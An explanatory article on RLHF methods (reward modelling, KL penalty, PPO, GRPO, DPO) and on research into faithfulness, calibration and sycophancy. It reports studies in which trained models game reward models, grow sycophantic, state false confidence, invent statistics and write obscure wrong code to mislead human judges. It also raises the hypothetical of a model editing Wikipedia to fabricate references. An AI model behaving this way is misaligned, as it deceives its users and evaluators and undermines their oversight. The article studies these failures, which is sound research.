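# Training language models for faithfulness and calibrated trust with the methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback

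## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what else could it reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for one. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains to earn high scores from the second. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the field's main reference a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between clips of Atari play and trained a program on their choices. From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. According to Lambert,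 it is largely the stage that shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

The training algorithm needs a number for each answer and works the same way whether that number measures human preference or something else. Developers have therefore tried to reward models for staying within the supplied sources, stating their confidence honestly, and declining to answer when the evidence is thin. Following the ordinary method through on a single question is the easiest way to see what they had to change and what they could keep.

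### The recipe on one question

The question is "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?", and the correct answer is 1889.

A language model fresh from its first training only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, therefore trains it to imitate example answers, by making the following quantity small:

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

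Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The loss shrinks as the example answer becomes more probable. This step produces the starting policy, $\pi_0$.

The second step collects preference pairs. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers to the question, each half the time: "It opened in 1889, for the World's Fair in Paris" and "It opened in 1899". A human judge sees both and picks the first. The label records only that choice, with no correction or reason.

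The third step turns such choices into a score. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a reward $r(x,y)$. To connect rewards with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

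The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. With $y_w$ for the answer the judge chose and $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected, the reward model trains to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

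If the reward model gives the 1889 answer +1 and the 1899 answer −1, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. Swapping the scores raises the loss to about 2.13.

The last step optimises the policy against the reward. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the answers that score well. A second term, the KL penalty, holds the policy near its starting point:

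$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over answers the current policy would write. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy matches the starting policy and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $b$, which most papers write as β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

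Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for this kind of training with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation, which needed no human labels. To collect more comparisons at a time, they had a contractor rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Contractors judging the finished models preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

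The judges behind those numbers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of new contractors 70% of the time, nearly as well as one person predicting another. But the loss doesn't record whether a judge picked the 1889 answer because it was true, because it mentioned the World's Fair or because it was longer. If judges tend to like added detail, the model is rewarded for adding it, whether or not it is true. When aims conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) notes that the popular open collections of preference pairs are general-purpose and were gathered without explicit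 thought for truthfulness or the other parts of trustworthiness.

### What the penalty does

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the starting policy with each answer reweighted by exp(reward/$b$). The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single prompt, the objective equals $b\log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

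In the Eiffel Tower example, both answers start at 50%, with rewards of +1 and −1. For $b = 1$, the weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the better answer's probability rises to 2.72/(2.72 + 0.37), or about 88%. For $b = 0.1$, the weights are $e^{10}$ and $e^{-10}$, so the better answer's probability rises to nearly 100%, and the worse one appears about twice in a billion samples. With a heavy penalty of $b = 10$, the better answer's probability rises only to 55%.

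At $b = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the wrong date in 12% of answers, because eliminating those errors would add more to the penalty than to the reward. A policy that always gave the better answer would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, for a net 0.31. The optimal policy, which gives the better answer 88% of the time, gets an average reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.33, for a net 0.43.

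The penalty makes sense because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to the kind of answer the starting policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Outside that region, a high score may mean nothing. The resulting failure is called reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without gaining the property that the reward was meant to measure.

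The formula also shows that the result depends heavily on the starting policy. If that policy had given the 1889 answer only 1% of the time, the same rewards with $b = 1$ would raise this to about 7%. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward. This matters for behaviour a model rarely shows by itself, such as admitting that it does not know, and is one reason to fine-tune on examples first.

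### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Nobody can compute the best policy directly from the formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approximate it step by step, usually with one of three algorithms.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the one behind InstructGPT. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO works out an advantage $A$, which is how much better the answer did than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, one more copy of the network, which predicts at every token the reward still to come. PPO then maximises, token by token,

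$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer gets no further push from the current batch once its probability has risen by 20%. The clip limits a single round of updates, while the KL penalty limits the whole journey away from the starting policy.

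Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model, and so without the memory that an extra network takes up. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with those of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four sampled answers to the Eiffel Tower question earn +1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success thus gets a bigger push than a common one. Lambert describes the division by the standard deviation as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and some variants of GRPO leave it out.

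When all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model then learns nothing from the question, and only the KL term can change it. Many developers therefore filter their questions before training, keeping those that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. The same problem arises when rewarding any other property. For example, a bonus for declining to answer has no effect if none of the sampled answers ever declines.

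Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = b\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + b\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from preference pairs:

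$$-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - b\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training on it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. If judges prefer the 1889 answer 88% of the time, the loss at $b = 1$ is lowest when the policy gives that answer 88% of the time, the same result as the longer route. The two routes agree only if judges sometimes differ. If every label on a pair favors the same answer, as happens when a fixed rule assigns the labels, the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move apart, and no finite gap minimizes it.

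Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. Lambert, who helped to make DPO popular, reports that methods which sample fresh answers continue to do better in large-scale training, though he admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

The choice of algorithm limits who or what can judge answers when rewarding something new. PPO and GRPO need each answer scored as soon as the model writes it, so the scores must come from a reward model or an automatic check rather than a person. DPO needs only a fixed set of answer pairs, which people can label at their own pace.

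### Properties that preference does not name

The prompt might also include a web page that wrongly states that the tower opened in 1899. Search assistants answer questions using documents fetched for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The disagreement between the page and what the model learned in training is called a knowledge conflict.

The answer "It opened in 1899" is now faithful but false. An answer is faithful, or "grounded", if the supplied sources support its claims. It is factual if its claims are true, whether or not the sources support them. "It opened in 1889" is factual but not faithful. People who complain of "hallucination" may mean either kind of failure. Ouyang and colleagues measured both under the heading of truthfulness. They counted made-up content in tasks where the output should contain only what the input contains, and they tested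 the model on questions about the world. They treated honesty separately, as a match between what a model states and what it believes, and said they had no way to measure it.

Some tasks call for faithfulness to the source, and others for factual accuracy. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what it says, including any mistakes, but someone who asks a search assistant when the Eiffel Tower opened wants the correct year, even if the page it finds is wrong. A careful writer might satisfy both requirements with "The page gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889", though the second half would count as unsupported under a strict test of faithfulness.

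A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so it is hard to judge from one preference pair. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

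Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient. If the page described the tower's ironwork but gave no date, a model restricted to the page should abstain. A model that abstains on everything never says anything false or unsupported, so training that rewards abstention must also penalize abstaining too often.

Reliance on a source is the degree to which the source determined the answer. The natural test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes too. If the page had said 1889, a model could have ignored it and still given a faithful answer from memory. Reliance can also be misplaced, as it is when a model follows the false page. Sensible reliance means following a source as far as it deserves belief, which requires some judgement of the source as well as the answer.

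### Which parts can change

Suppose a developer wants faithfulness and tells the human judges to prefer whichever answer the page supports, so they now choose 1899. The reward model learns to give that answer +1 and the other −1, and with $b = 1$ the best policy gives this false date 88% of the time. The optimiser and the numbers in the calculation are the same as before, but the judges' labels for the two answers are swapped.

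Three parts of this method can therefore vary: who judges, what the judge sees, and how a judgement becomes a number. The judge can be a person, another language model following written instructions, or a fixed rule. The judge can also see supporting evidence. In WebGPT and GopherCite, two early systems that answered questions with evidence from documents, people still judged the answers, but with that evidence in front of them. To turn judgements into numbers, a Bradley–Terry score suits comparisons, a 1 or 0 suits a check with a definite result, and a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the speaker reports the true probability, suits stated confidence.

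The optimisation step stays the same whatever the scores or labels are meant to measure. PPO, GRPO and DPO use only those scores or labels, so they favour any answer that the scores or labels favour, even if it is unfaithful or poorly calibrated.

Many later methods use neither human feedback nor a learned reward model, so strictly speaking they are not RLHF. For example, in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) keep PPO and the KL penalty but use string matching to reward a model according to whether its answer contains what the supplied text says. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues named the broader family reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In these methods, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This kind of training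 produced the reasoning models of 2025.

Developers of those models have often also switched off the KL penalty by setting $b$ to zero, because rewards for checked mathematics and code proved harder to over-optimise than a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward is then the only guide, which is a reasonable risk when the check is a unit test. A string match on a date and a model's assessment of whether a passage supports a sentence are weaker checks, so developers who reward faithfulness have more reason to keep the penalty.

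## Does training on ordinary human preferences make a model truthful?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But two years later, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% when they trained smaller models on different preference data.

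### A loss that begins before reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their preference pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a collection of conversations with model-written replies. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies from about 100,000 pairs, then ran PPO and DPO separately. They tested the models before training, after the imitation step and after PPO or DPO.

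In the truthfulness test, the model had to pick the correct answer to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions from four or five options. In the stereotype test, it had to say whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements, and its rate of agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, an increase of 150%. In the ethics test, it read 983 descriptions of wrong actions and had to say whether each action was wrong. The share it failed to condemn fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, a relative improvement of 31%.

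The ethics gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Every action in that test was morally wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer, while in the stereotype test "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test. Li and colleagues suggest that the stereotype result reflects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

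Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any reward was used, caused most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotype agreement. PPO and DPO did not undo the damage. This makes the conflict with InstructGPT less stark, because InstructGPT imitated example answers written by OpenAI's contractors, whereas these four models imitated replies that another language model had written and a judge had preferred to an alternative. The tests also differed, and choosing an answer from a list takes a different skill from writing a truthful one.

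A calibration study from the year before points to the same stage. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right has an error of 0.3.

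Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions and responses made its calibration worse, and that the harm grew with more passes over the data. Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 machine-written examples, did more damage than conversations written by volunteers. Running PPO afterwards added no significant error, but GPT-4 had ranked the answers for their reward model, so this did not test human preferences. They also ran PPO with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and that had limited the damage to calibration in their fine-tuning experiments. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its next token, which can behave differently from the confidence a model states in writing.

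### Confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy claiming 7 to 10 above the copy claiming 0 to 3, whether the answer was the good or the bad one of its original pair. When the good answer had the low confidence score and the bad answer the high one, the reward models rated the bad answer higher far more often than they did without the confidence scores.

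Their first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each answer appears with a high confidence $h$ and a low confidence $l$, and the loss teaches the reward model to prefer the high one on the chosen answer $y_w$ and the low one on the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,h)-r(x,y_w,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_l,l)-r(x,y_l,h)\big)$$

The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO. It strips out the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

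$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average earns an extra 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, and an answer 1 below average loses 0.8 for the same claim.

These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The middle column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

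| Training | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Plain PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% |

Plain PPO improved calibration here, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. With direct answers, it lowered the calibration error of Llama3-8B on four of six datasets and raised that of Mistral-7B by less than two points on five of six. The third row is better evidence of harm. Once the training prompts asked for a confidence figure, the uncorrected reward model's bias could take effect, and stated confidence lost nearly all connection with whether the answers were right. The corrections cut the calibration error but made right answers no easier to tell from wrong ones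 than they were before PPO, so on this dataset they seem mostly to have lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike.

Both corrections are easy to apply because they don't require the correct answers, but for the same reason they reward confidence in any answer the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives a persuasive error a high score, PPO-C rewards the policy for expressing high confidence in it. The adjustment is also linear in $s$, so the stated confidence that earns the most reward is always 0% or 100%. Proper scoring rules, covered in a later section, avoid both problems when the correct answers are known.

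Reward models show a similar bias against ordinary hedging words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with added markers of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. A policy trained on such scores therefore does best by making plain statements. Readers then rely too heavily on emphatically worded answers, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found in every language it tested.

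### Length and citations

A preference for length is the oldest of these biases and the easiest to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over supervised fine-tuning. The paper traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned from the preference data to favor longer responses.

Judges comparing search assistants also see citations, another surface feature. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 from people who put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants and chose the better reply. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave each feature a coefficient for how strongly it was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number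 of citations.

For about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In an otherwise even contest, one more unit of supporting citations (on the study's normalised scale) would raise the chance of winning to 57.2% (coefficient 0.29), and one more unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7% (coefficient 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

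These are correlations, and a language model judged whether the citations supported the claims. Answers with many citations may also be better in ways the study did not measure. Many of the irrelevant citations were close to relevant, such as a page on a related subject or a source that fell slightly short of supporting the claim, and a user would have to open the page to notice. Still, these votes would give a reward model almost no training signal to favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

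### Answers that convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether such rewards teach persuasion, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and to argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each programming problem. This reward stood in for a human judge, because a pilot study had shown that people judging code mostly write a few simple tests.

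After PPO, 35 hired readers and 10 students judged the real outputs. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
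| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues trained a model on ordinary human preferences, its correctness barely changed. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers, and in one case a reader agreed with a false claim because of made-up statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

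In 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, undercut much of this by re-examining the code. The training code had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the passages and could not tell whether an answer was correct, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

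Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

In a reply to the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team says that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges with no time to check a long article. The second point is partly reasonable, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but it does not explain why the policy had to answer without the passage. The human results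 still show how these particular models affected their judges, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than their frequent citation suggests. The rerun indicates that the same kind of preference reward can teach accuracy when both the policy and the reward model have access to the evidence.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias

A biased judge need not produce a biased policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does, starting from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Their case is a user who states a false belief, such as "I think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. Optimisation changes that share by

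$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/b)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0. With $b=1$, agreement rises to 40%, and halving the penalty to $b=0.5$ raises it to 65%. A policy that knows the date well and agrees only 1% of the time rises to just under 3% with $b=1$, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small.

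When training pushes the model only weakly, only the average rewards matter. A stronger push gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose corrections earn 0, nine in ten agreeing answers earn −1, and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 4. Agreement then earns less than correction on average. A heavy penalty of $b=10$ keeps the push weak, and the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With $b=1$, it rises to 59%. A developer who checks only average rewards can therefore miss a bias that appears once training pushes harder.

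The same algebra covers any feature of an answer, including flat assertion or a string of citations. The reward learns its tilt from comparisons between an answer with the feature and one without it. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who share a misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. Search Arena has users vote on answers to their own prompts, because only they know what the question was for.

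To see how common the tilt is, they wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Larger samples increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. The reward therefore favoured correcting the user on most prompts, which helps explain how one training method can produce both InstructGPT's gains and the losses elsewhere.

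Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing. Whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, the developer subtracts $b\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of each agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief. In the simple example above, this penalty is 1, which equals the advantage that agreement had. They have not trained a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. Both penalties need an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

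### Older models and current ones

The models that Li, Zhu, Leng, Wen and their colleagues trained all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the Search Arena votes concern 13 systems from spring 2025. None of these studies measures how preference training affects the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the stage-by-stage comparison on those models would require copies from before and after each stage, which companies seldom release for their best systems.

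Li and colleagues expected the same trends in larger models because earlier work had found that size alone did not make models more trustworthy in these respects. The formula above gives some reason to doubt this for plain factual questions. A model that can reliably answer a question seldom starts out agreeing with the error, so training has less to amplify. That protection disappears on questions that are hard for the model, and judges are also easiest to fool on those questions.

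Deployed products have shown the problem too. In a 2025 account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed a regression in its model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from the ratings of hired annotators.

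## What happened when human judges were asked to check the evidence?

Judges are easy to mislead when they have no practical way to check an answer. WebGPT and GopherCite were the first large attempts to help judges check answers by attaching quotations from web pages. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer from what it found. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, built from the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher.

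Without a source, a person judging the claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" has to look up the date, and judging a technical claim may take an expert. If the claim comes with a quotation, the judge only has to decide whether the quotation supports it. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes labels more accurate and consistent, because there is a clear procedure for checking a claim against a source. They did not require their contractors to do their own research, and Menick and colleagues told theirs not to use outside tools.

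WebGPT's contractors still needed about 10 minutes for each comparison, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's judges had. References did not make the judgement easy, but they may have helped, since paragraph-long explanations may be harder to compare than InstructGPT's answers.

### WebGPT

WebGPT worked in a text-only browser. At each step it read a summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, then issued a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotations.

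GPT-3 could not yet use these commands, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in a graphical version of the browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced an imitation model. Contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model.

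In the full procedure, judges had to rate how trustworthy each source was, mark how well each claim was supported, and then choose the more useful answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Judges were supposed to give unsupported information the most weight in their final choice. But for most of the project, everything except the final choice was optional in nine comparisons out of ten, and the reward model was trained only on that choice. The reward therefore favoured well-supported answers only to the extent that the judges' final choices did.

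Nakano and colleagues used the reward model to train the imitation model with PPO and, separately, to do rejection sampling, which draws many answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Judges preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and the best of 64 samples 68% of the time. Running PPO before the sampling added little.

One likely reason is that 64 attempts let the model visit many more pages and choose among them with hindsight. Another is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models and rejection sampling, so it may have been less reliable on PPO's answers. Picking the best of 64 can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely, which limits the KL divergence from the imitation model to log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO run reached a divergence of about 12, so it could shift further toward answers that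 the reward model scored wrongly.

The final WebGPT system used the best of 64 samples without PPO. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. These judges applied much the same criteria used to train the reward model, so a separate test is useful. New contractors with minimal instructions compared WebGPT's answers, stripped of citations, with the top-voted Reddit answers, and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time.

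Nakano and colleagues also noted a problem with their own reward. The judge sees only the quotations the model chose, so training encourages the model to pick references that will convince the judge, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. In a test on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions worded as if the false belief were true seemed to draw more inaccurate answers than neutral or sceptical ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much.

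The WebGPT paper suggests debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. It also describes a more extreme failure, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. The paper considers the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow links.

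### GopherCite

Menick and colleagues divided the checking between software and people. GopherCite wrote each answer in a fixed format, with a claim, a page title and a quotation, so that software could confirm that the quotation appeared word for word on the page. During reinforcement learning, a misquotation or a wrong title lost the model some reward. People then answered the two questions that software could not:

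- Is the answer plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply to the question?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the judge that the whole answer is true?

Judges also chose the better of two answers. If only one passed both tests, their instructions told them to choose it, so the preference label depended more on support than it did in WebGPT. Of the first 100 candidate judges, only 24 matched the researchers' own ratings often enough to be selected. The pool eventually grew to 113.

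The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. People had rated about 27,400 of them. The other 5,817 came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that the researchers automatically converted into questions and answers. In some of these pairs, both answers made the same claim, but one quoted the real evidence and the other quoted random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 converted pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

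The reward model learned two tasks at once, and its loss was the average of the two:

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\tfrac12\big[-\log q\big]$$

The left half is the usual preference loss. In the right half, $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label for whether an answer was both plausible and supported. This auxiliary loss trained the reward model on support directly, as well as through preferences.

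Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so that it would have the same information as the human judge. This was more than the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had, since they received no evidence. But neither the reward model nor the judge could detect whether the next sentence on the page reversed the meaning of the quotation, or whether several other studies had failed to replicate the one quoted.

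The table gives the share of answers that judges found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains factual queries, mostly with short answers, while ELI5 contains questions that need explanations.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 75% | 67% |

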